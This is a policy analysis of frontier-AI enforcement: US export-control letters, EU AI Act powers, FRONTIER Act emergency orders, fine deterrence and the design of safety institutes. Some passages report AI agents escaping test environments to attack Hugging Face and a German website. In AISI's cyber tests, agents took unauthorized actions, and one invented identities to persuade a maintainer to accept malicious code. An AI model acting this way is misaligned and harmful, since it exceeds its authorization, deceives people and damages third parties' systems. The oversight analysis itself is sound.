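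The general worry about hacking was well founded, as the British institute's Zero Energy results later confirmed. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis writes that the controls may have reflected a legitimate cyber concern but may also have been misguided or disproportionate. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the unwritten licensing system, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

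Some of the secrecy also makes sense. Publishing a jailbreak before the company fixes it would help attackers copy it. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments would learn what the agency can measure. But these reasons don't justify hiding which office decides, how long it has to do so or how a company can appeal. They also weaken with time. Officials could have explained the June decision once Anthropic's safeguards satisfied them.

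### The critics and the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic says the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but only under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* also supports AI oversight, but objects that the administration chose the fastest and least accountable instrument it had. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials are left with blunt tools because they lack a standard process and proportionate remedies.

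The shutdown also hurt people who were using the models to protect computer systems. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an open letter from security experts who said the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. The public evidence is not strong enough to show that there was no such risk. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* cautioned at the time that almost everything known about the episode was secondhand, and that much of it came from people with an interest in the outcome.

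Secrecy also favors companies that are already part of the process. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the August preview. Small developers may not face review because their models are less advanced, but they can still be at a disadvantage if they depend on another company's model. A security startup that wasn't on the list for GPT-5.6 had to wait 12 days while its approved competitors used the model. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other.

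Suspicion was especially strong because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

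The evidence doesn't establish that the June letter was retaliation, though some of it points that way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated when the letter arrived, and Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. But Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, and OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the government, also had to limit a launch. Lutnick never published detailed reasons that could have answered the suspicion, and other companies may reasonably conclude that a dispute with one department could affect their next release.

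### What a licensing statute would and would not change

Some of these problems would also arise under a proper licensing law. US and British officials helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the jailbreak still surfaced within three days. A licensing authority that had approved the model would have faced the same decision on June 12. The law would have to define how serious a jailbreak must be to justify suspending a license, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. A rule that suspended any model with a known jailbreak could take every frontier model off the market.

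The timing of the decision also matters under any licensing system. OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for a new model, whereas Legion lost one on which it had already built its platform. This is a good argument for reviewing models before general release and starting with a limited group of customers. The June and July approvals suggest that officials can decide within weeks, but they covered only a few models from two companies, and one case took daily negotiations.

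Using export law caused other problems. A safety license would apply to a model regardless of its users' nationality, and Congress could require officials to apply the same test to comparable models from different companies. Export rules also generally don't cover software that is already widely available, so the government has the most power over online services and little over published weights.

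Congress can't prevent this kind of licensing just by rejecting the licensing bills. A future Commerce Secretary could send another letter unless a court rules that using a model is not an export or Congress forbids the practice. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict models to come with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. A law could still let officials act within 90 minutes, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless they gave reasons and a judge agreed. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to justify the June 12 letter in court by June 26, the day he let the first approved organizations use Mythos 5 again.

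## Enforcement: information powers, fines and orders to stop

Anthropic had good reason to obey the June letter within hours, since defying it could have meant large fines and prison. Enforcement of ordinary duties to test or report is much weaker. A regulator usually starts by demanding documents. If it has stronger powers, it can test a model against the company's wishes, order changes, impose a fine or take the model off the market. Some laws also allow prison for people who defy an order. The EU already has most of these powers. In the United States, three states can seek fairly small fines, and Congress is considering an emergency power to stop a model.

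### The EU's powers, from a question to a withdrawal

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Suppose its AI Office learns that an outsider has copied L4's weights, and also suspects that the toxin filter is weak.

The Office could begin with an informal exchange, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. If that fails, the Commission can send a formal request for documents and information, which Larkfield must answer. A company that ignores the request can expect a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. False or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

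If the documents aren't enough to settle the matter, the Office can evaluate L4 itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Larkfield would have to give the evaluators access, which can include the source code.

The Commission can then tell Larkfield to meet a duty it has neglected, or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found. It can also restrict L4's sale in Europe, withdraw the model or recall it. Larkfield could avoid this by offering commitments, such as a stronger filter and better security. The Commission can make these commitments binding before it closes the case. The Act sets no time limit on a restriction.

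The Commission can fine a company at each of these formal stages. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a laboratory that lives on investors' money and has no revenue could still be fined up to €15 million. Larkfield would see the Commission's preliminary findings and could reply to them. The EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Act has no prison terms for developers.

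### Four months of questions

The Commission used the new powers for the first time in late August. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the "most advanced" models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

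By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One topic was whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

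Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the summer's break-ins had hit any organisations based in the EU. They may well have, since Hugging Face has a large office in Paris and Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So after four months of enforcement, the EU is publicly known to have used only the mildest of its powers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra during those months.

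### Whether a test that escapes is exempt research

A formal case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the exemption covers the companies' tests, and this is the natural reading, at least for an unreleased model. The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

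The Act gives the Commission some support by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this helps the Commission little. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI didn't intend the models to attack Hugging Face.

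The Commission's case is probably strongest for a model that had already reached customers, as GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI's duties for that model had begun, and it would be odd if they lapsed whenever staff ran a test. Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, though a careful company might do so without accepting that the Act required it.

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen says the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. Whether they are depends on which interpretation the courts accept. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not use the AI Act to punish a company whose unreleased model attacked a European hospital during a test.

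### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the US government act much faster. As introduced in July, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order can be narrow. For example, it might close L4 to anonymous customers, or apply only until Larkfield has fixed the toxin filter.

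The bill's definitions make this finding easier to make than it sounds. A catastrophic risk, much as in the state laws, is a "foreseeable and material" risk of mass casualties or damage, and an imminent one is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the disaster itself, so a Secretary could find that L4 poses a material risk today even if nobody expects an attack this year. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, so the sponsors should say which reading they intend.

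The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. Suppose the Secretary serves the order on July 1.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1 | The order takes effect and L4 goes offline |
| July 11 | Last day for Larkfield to ask for a hearing |
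| August 10 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if Larkfield asked on July 11 |
| August 15 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days unless a final order has replaced it |
| November 8 | A final order issued on August 10 lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and Larkfield gets to see that evidence. But an officer chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. If Larkfield meets the order's conditions for ending it, the Secretary must lift it.

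The weakest part is the role of the courts. Larkfield could challenge a provisional order in court only by claiming that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn an arbitrary or unlawful order. In the example, L4 would be offline for 40 days before a judge could consider whether the order made sense. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on August 15 and issued no final one, no judge would ever consider that question.

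The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, which would fit easily within that period. The bill has other checks, requiring the Secretary to send every order to Congress within three days and barring a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. Those would help, but a company on bad terms with the administration would most need access to a judge.

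The U.S. House of Representatives text also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt to restrict a model on that ground. This rule would limit the use of export-control letters, though perhaps not by much. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

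Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. The Attorney General could also get a court to enforce the order without showing the irreparable harm that courts usually require. Anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. Larkfield's other breaches would carry lower penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to report an incident or hire an auditor, and $10,000 a day for failing to register.

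To use an order well, the Secretary would need good information about the model. The Secretary could stop a model from any frontier developer, but only the largest developers would have a licensed verifier to alert officials. Unlike EU law, the bill gives officials no power to test a model themselves. If the danger came from the investor-funded laboratory with no revenue, the Secretary would have to rely on the laboratory's own incident reports, a whistleblower or the intelligence agencies.

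The deadlines above follow the July text. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Hashim and colleagues noted that it still sets no binding safety standards. Officials could therefore act if a required document were missing or a catastrophe were imminent, but would have little to enforce in other cases.

Another bipartisan House bill that appeared on the same day in July would require companies to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make a shutdown order based on imminent catastrophic risk unenforceable unless the kill-switch bill expressly mentioned the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. But the switch would be a useful addition, because a company can't obey an order to stop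 a model if it has lost track of the copies its own staff are running.

### What a fine deters

The state laws rely on much smaller penalties. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, sues over breaches of the main duties. All three laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and New York allows up to $3 million for later ones. California's fines apply only to large developers, for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow their own safety frameworks. California's law doesn't count each day as a new violation, so a report that arrived 30 days late might cost at most $1 million there, and up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act.

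Now suppose Larkfield has grown to $40 billion in yearly revenue, or about $110 million a day.

| Penalty | Maximum | How long Larkfield takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| State fine, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to report or to hire an auditor | $1 million a day | 13 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | 2 hours and 11 minutes for each day |
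| EU fine of 3% | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught and fined, exceeds what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose Larkfield could gain $50 million by skipping a required test and releasing its next model early. A $1 million state fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The full EU fine of $1.2 billion would deter it if the chance of being caught and fined were above about 4% ($50 million divided by $1.2 billion).

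But regulators rarely start with the maximum fine. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, was €120 million against X in December 2025, two years after it opened the investigation. The law allows fines of up to 6% of revenue. If Larkfield expected a fine of $200 million, the chance of being fined would have to be above 25%.

State fines have some effect beyond their size because a company usually faces an investigation and a public lawsuit before it pays one. These can worry customers and turn up documents that victims use in their own cases. Larkfield might fear that more than the $1 million fine, but it would face neither if the attorney general never learned about the skipped test.

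Detection is hardly a problem when a company openly defies an order, because anyone can see that the service is still running. The weakness is the size of the fine. If L4 brings in $33 million of profit a day, Larkfield would be $23 million a day better off keeping it online and paying the $10 million daily fine. Over the 45 days of a provisional order, it would pay $450 million to keep almost $1.5 billion. Enforcement therefore has to rely mostly on the court order and the prison term, which a chief executive can't pass on to shareholders as they could a fine.

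The same fine of $10 million a day would ruin a company with $200 million in yearly revenue, which earns about $550,000 a day. Congress could instead set the daily maximum at half a company's daily revenue, with a floor for laboratories with no revenue. Larkfield would risk $55 million a day, more than its profit from L4, and the smaller company would risk about $275,000.

Secret internal use is harder to deter. Suppose Larkfield takes L4 offline for customers but lets its researchers keep using it for the 45 days, with a 10% chance that officials find out. The expected fine is $45 million, which the company might accept in exchange for faster research. If evaluators inside the company or better protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected fine would rise to $225 million without any change in the law's penalties.

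### Whether federal law should displace the states

Members of Congress who want national rules have repeatedly proposed overriding, or preempting, the state laws. The June discussion draft would freeze state laws for three years. Unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

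The FRONTIER Act as introduced was narrower. It would have blocked states from imposing duties on frontier developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists all three state laws as targets. States would have kept their general laws, rules on how businesses use AI, and protections for minors.

Supporters of the bill want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, promised developers "clear rules of the road". A developer sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can set the rule for all of them, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. State agencies are also poorly placed to assess a threat when doing so requires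 classified intelligence.

The patchwork is still fairly small, though. The three states define a critical safety incident the same way and require much the same facts in reports. Sending one more short report costs a $40 billion company almost nothing. The argument would be stronger if many states wrote their own technical standards, or if California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 operations while others kept 10^26.

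Opponents of preemption worry about who would enforce the rules if the federal government didn't. A Commerce Secretary can neglect a law or go easy on a favored company, while a state attorney general doesn't work for the President. The July bill partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general who signed up to receive federal reports sue under the federal law, whose penalty of $1 million a day is far stronger than the fines in their own laws. But they could not sue over a violation while a federal case about it was pending, and a federal suit would freeze any state case already under way. If the federal government then resolved the matter with a cheap settlement, the state's case would probably be over.

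The July text would also have blocked state laws immediately, while giving developers a year to publish the federal safety framework and the Under Secretary up to 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If the bill had passed on January 1, California might have lost the power to demand a report on a January breakout before any federal office was ready to receive one.

The current federal bills don't override stronger state laws, but the dispute over whether to do so continues. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators who wanted to pair an override with a power to block models also wanted a "duty of care" for AI companies. That trade could be worthwhile if the federal duties were strong and already in force. A better bargain would make the formalities uniform, so that one report satisfied every government, and leave state attorneys general free to sue. Congress would get most of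 the benefit of national rules without depending on one office to enforce them.

### What an order can't undo

All these powers depend on the company still controlling its model. If Larkfield has published L4's weights, an order can make it take the file down but can't remove the copies other people have downloaded. At two bytes each, L4's 2×10^11 active parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in less than an hour over a one-gigabit connection. Even if a verifier referred the matter within the 72 hours the bill allows and the Secretary acted the same afternoon, thousands of people might already have the file.

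An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of L4, and new models trained largely on its outputs after the order. It would bind Larkfield, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted together with them. A website that kept distributing the weights on Larkfield's behalf might be bound too. The order would not bind a stranger in another country who fine-tuned a copy alone, nor would it cover a model that someone had distilled from L4 before the order.

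Stolen weights are worse, because officials may not know who has them. Police can arrest a thief they can find, and courts can order cloud companies to shut down any copy that is found, but a $10 million daily fine wouldn't deter a foreign intelligence service running L4 on its own computers. And if L4 has already told someone how to make the toxin, or found them a flaw in a hospital's network, withdrawing the model doesn't remove that knowledge.

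Enforcement against theft therefore has to come before the theft, so the Commission's mild August questions about stolen models matter more than they seem to. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Attorney General fine a large developer up to $1 million a day for breaking its own security rules. If protecting L4 properly costs Larkfield $200 million a year, or about $550,000 a day, the maximum fine makes good security cheaper when the chance of being caught and fined is above 55%. An annual audit could plausibly achieve that if the auditor inspects the computers as well as the paperwork.

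## What AI safety institutes can do in a binding regime

An official who wants to restrict L4 because of its weak toxin filter needs someone who can show that the filter is weak. In Britain and the United States, much of the government's expertise in testing models is in the safety institutes, which can't compel a developer to do anything. A binding law could give an institute any of four roles.

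| Role | What the institute receives | What it decides | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Whatever the regulator or developer passes on | What to recommend | The regulator, which can ignore the advice |
| Official tester | The model, by right, for a set number of days | Which tests to run and what to report | A court on access; the regulator on what to do about the results |
| Supervisor of private verifiers | Verifiers' applications and their reports on developers | Who gets and keeps a license to verify | A court, or a minister if the law allows it |
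| Regulator | License applications, test results and incident reports | Whether a developer may train, use or release a model | A court, or a minister if the law allows it |

### What each role needs

The smallest change would be to make an institute an adviser. If a regulator asked whether to rely on Larkfield's own test of the toxin filter, the institute could reply that 60 attempts are too few, but the regulator could still accept the test. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended that the British institute advise government and develop testing methods, with a statute to limit political control over it. The paper suggested copying the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while a separate office enforces the rules. The statute could be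 short, since it would mainly have to protect the institute's independence and let the regulator show it confidential files.

An official tester would get L4 whether or not Larkfield agreed. The law would have to set the number of days, require the helpful-only version and set the consequences if Larkfield refuses. This role needs the most testers and computing power. Some proposals for access are much weaker. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let federal evaluators request a developer's figures on how much AI development happens without human review. But *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, describes this as an addition to the government's testing agreements, which companies sign voluntarily.

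The June 2026 discussion draft in Congress would have had CAISI supervise private verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI could have revoked a verifier's license for using obsolete methods or failing to stay independent. It would also have received the verifiers' audits and the developers' incident reports.

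A supervisor needs fewer testers, but it still needs some. Suppose verifiers produce ten assessments a year and CAISI repeats two of them, with 12 people working for four weeks each time. That is 96 person-weeks, or about two full-time jobs. But CAISI would need all 12 people at once, so it would have to borrow a testing team or keep one busy with other work between assessments.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the British institute into a full regulator. The proposal would require licenses for training runs above 10^25 operations, for large data centers and for applications that use a licensed model. A new AI Security Board could order a model to be shut down. The regulator would need lawyers, inspectors and an appeals process as well as testers.

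The institute would also have a great many applications to process. ControlAI sets the data-center threshold at 10^17 operations per second, which about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach at their theoretical peak speed. A cluster of that size would need about 34 years to train L4. The institute could spend much of its time licensing university computers that pose little danger.

### Access by goodwill

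Britain has had the most success with voluntary access. On July 8, 2026, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the arrangement before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, which later published *Guardrails for growth*. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he credits this success to "state capacity", meaning the skill the government has built up by working with the companies. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a legal right to test models before release, and only Britain among them had pre-release access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He didn't rule out putting access into law, but said any new mechanism should be judged by whether it secured the same result.

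Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that the access wasn't good enough. He said the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models. But he accepted Maynard's point that Britain couldn't stop their release, and added that it couldn't stop powerful Chinese models either.

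Narayan's case weakened in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a report that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, but a company's goodwill is of limited use if its own government can ask it to withhold a model.

A British law might not have helped much. Suppose it banned the sale of L4 in Britain until the institute had tested it, and the White House told Larkfield to wait 17 days before handing it over. If Larkfield earns $40 billion a year and 4% of that comes from Britain, 17 days of British sales are worth about $75 million, and it would lose less than that because customers could keep paying for the old model. Larkfield would probably accept that loss rather than risk a fight with Washington, and British companies would get the new model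 late.

Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview on December 6. He warned that a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas. This objection is strong when a country with a small share of the market acts alone. It would be weaker if Britain and the EU asked for the same testing access on the same dates, since a developer that refused would give up both markets.

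Giving an institute regulatory powers could also make companies less candid with it. Suppose a Larkfield engineer mentions to a visiting tester over coffee that a strange prompt sometimes gets past L4's filter. The tester can try it that afternoon. If the tester's employer could block the release, Larkfield's lawyers might insist on written questions, and the engineer would keep quiet. The Tony Blair Institute's paper opposed making AISI a regulator on the grounds that this would undermine AISI's position as a trusted technical body.

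Research and enforcement can also conflict inside an institute. A researcher who finds a new way to defeat a filter usually wants to share it with other testers, while a lawyer preparing a case against Larkfield may want to keep it secret for months. Staff might come to prefer tests that find clear violations over exploratory work that could reveal unknown dangers.

### Investigators and regulators in aviation

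In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 Congress made it fully independent, because an investigator may have to criticize the department's decisions.

After a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, the NTSB blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor and also the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in the plane's type of cargo hold. The NTSB had recommended such equipment after a fire in 1988. If the FAA had investigated the crash itself, it would have had a strong reason to leave out its own failure.

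Separation can also delay action, because the NTSB can't make the FAA act. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people. That December the NTSB urged the FAA to reduce explosive vapor in fuel tanks. The FAA issued its final rule in 2008.

The NTSB has no power to fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but it can demand records, enter premises and examine wreckage. Manufacturers and airlines still lend their engineers to its investigations. They do so partly to influence the outcome, but the law also makes cooperation safer by barring the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This suggests that an AI safety institute could have a legal right to information and still get willing help, as long as a different body decides on punishment. The aviation example doesn't show how much cooperation would fall if the NTSB also handed out fines.

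Testing before release has to move faster than accident investigation. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer an NTSB recommendation. If an AI regulator took that long to answer a warning about L4, Larkfield could have released the model weeks before the answer came. A law that separated the tester from the regulator would have to require the regulator to reply in writing within days, and before the release date.

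Separation would also help when the institute itself makes a mistake. In late July, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions during AISI's cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real harm. If AISI were also the regulator, it would have to judge whether its own containment had been good enough.

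### What a statutory footing would change in Britain

"Statutory footing" can mean a law that protects the institute's independence or one that gives it a right to get models. The British government's original promise was closer to the first. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* quotes a plan to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role". Such a law might protect the institute's budget from a future minister, but it wouldn't have given the institute any new way to get models during those 17 days in September.

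Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of power to obtain models and the lack of power to halt deployment as separate gaps, so Parliament could fill them through different bodies. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. AISI could then continue testing models and leave the final decision on deployment to the new regulator.

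That division seems better than turning AISI into a regulator. It would give the institute the access that Maynard found lacking without making its researchers responsible for punishing companies. The October amendment to the cyber bill might provide some of the powers, if Smith is right about how broad it is, but ministers would still have to decide who uses them.

The institute also needs to answer to someone outside government. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting to gather evidence for its AI inquiry had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A statute could require the director to appear before Parliament and publish a yearly account of which models the institute tested, how long it had with each and what access developers refused.

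### CAISI and the new Under Secretary

CAISI's position is less secure because it has no statute of its own and little money. Its name has also changed again. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although the summer's bills use the older name.

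Congress has several plans for writing CAISI into law. A Senate bill by Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell would establish it by statute and require it to develop voluntary testing standards. The June House draft would have gone further by giving CAISI fees from verifiers and large developers, and the right to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

Cantwell has since moved toward compulsory rules. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles she published in October, under which NIST would set safety standards and both government and private testers would check models continuously. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, since that test requires classified knowledge, while private testers examine whether agents deceive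 their operators or escape. This would let CAISI concentrate on the tests that private firms can't easily do.

The FRONTIER Act would bypass CAISI. As introduced in July, it gives nearly all the work of running the law to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office it creates in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorizes no budget for the office, gives it no special hiring powers, and grants it only a narrow power to charge fees. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need.

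The office would still have only 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers' licenses and conflicts of interest, and to set up channels for incident reports. If the Secretary took three months to choose someone, and that person took four more to hire the first specialists, the deadline would pass before the specialists started work. Congress could provide the money in a separate bill, but it would be safer to put the budget, the hiring powers and a later deadline in the same law.

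Congress could also keep both offices, with CAISI testing models and the Under Secretary deciding what to do about the results. This would resemble the division between the NTSB and the FAA, except that both offices would answer to the Secretary of Commerce. The NTSB and the FAA also shared a department before 1974. CAISI would at least need the right to publish its findings without the Secretary's approval.

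In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers making CAISI the gatekeeper for releases. He sees advantages in a familiar kind of agency that can use classified information, but warns that the White House could interfere, as he thinks it did with Fable 5. He also notes that neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model, so even if CAISI became a very good tester under either bill, a dangerous result might not lead to a decision.

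### The EU's regulator and its outside testers

The EU took the opposite route from Britain, giving the Commission strong legal powers before its AI Office had comparable testing experience. The Office has reported more than 125 staff, but they also do research and help European companies adopt AI. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

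The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can appoint experts from the panel or elsewhere to evaluate the model. These experts would test L4 and report what they found, but the Commission would decide whether to restrict it. The EU's Court of Justice could overturn that decision.

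This arrangement lets the Office hire a specialist in toxins for six weeks without finding them a permanent post. It can also create conflicts of interest, because so few firms can test a frontier model. If Ashgrove evaluated L4 for Larkfield and the Office then hired Ashgrove to review that evaluation, Ashgrove would be checking its own work. The Office should exclude any firm that has recently worked for the developer, even if that leaves only one or two candidates.

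The EU offers only limited evidence on whether companies are less candid with a body that has enforcement powers. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered didn't satisfy the Office. Perhaps the companies would have shared more with a body that lacked such powers, but commercial secrecy could explain the gaps just as well. Narayan said that only Britain had comparable access outside the United States, but he said so in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, so his claim doesn't settle the question either.

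### How many testers 30 models need

Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). If a law required an institute to test 30 models every year, about twice that pace, and each test took 12 people four weeks, the institute would need 1,440 person-weeks of testing a year.

30 × 12 × 4 = 1,440 weeks of work

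The institute needs about 31 full-time testers if a new model arrives every 12 days, each tester works 46 weeks a year after holidays and training, and testers can move freely between models. If testers stay in teams of 12, the institute needs three teams, or 36 people.

Releases often cluster, partly because companies rush to respond to a rival's launch. If five models arrive on the same day, the three teams finish the first three after four weeks and the other two after eight. The last two developers would miss a 30-day deadline through no fault of their own. Testing all five at once would take 60 people. Most of them could do research in quieter months, a practical reason to keep research and testing in the same institute even if another body handles enforcement.

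The think tank IFP estimates the full cost of a CAISI technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, 36 testers would cost $12.6 million and 60 would cost $21 million. CAISI's entire budget for fiscal year 2026 was about $15 million, which came from a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The President's budget requested $27 million for 2027.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million for all the work the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, has put the need at close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Sexton wants CAISI to get at least that much.

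Britain has spent much more for its size. According to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, the government committed £400 million to the AI Security Institute (AISI) until the end of the decade, or about £67 million a year over six years. AISI's *Fourth progress report* counted just over 30 technical researchers in 2024, and the institute has since reported more than 100. That many researchers would be enough for the worst month in the example, but only if most of them stopped their other work.

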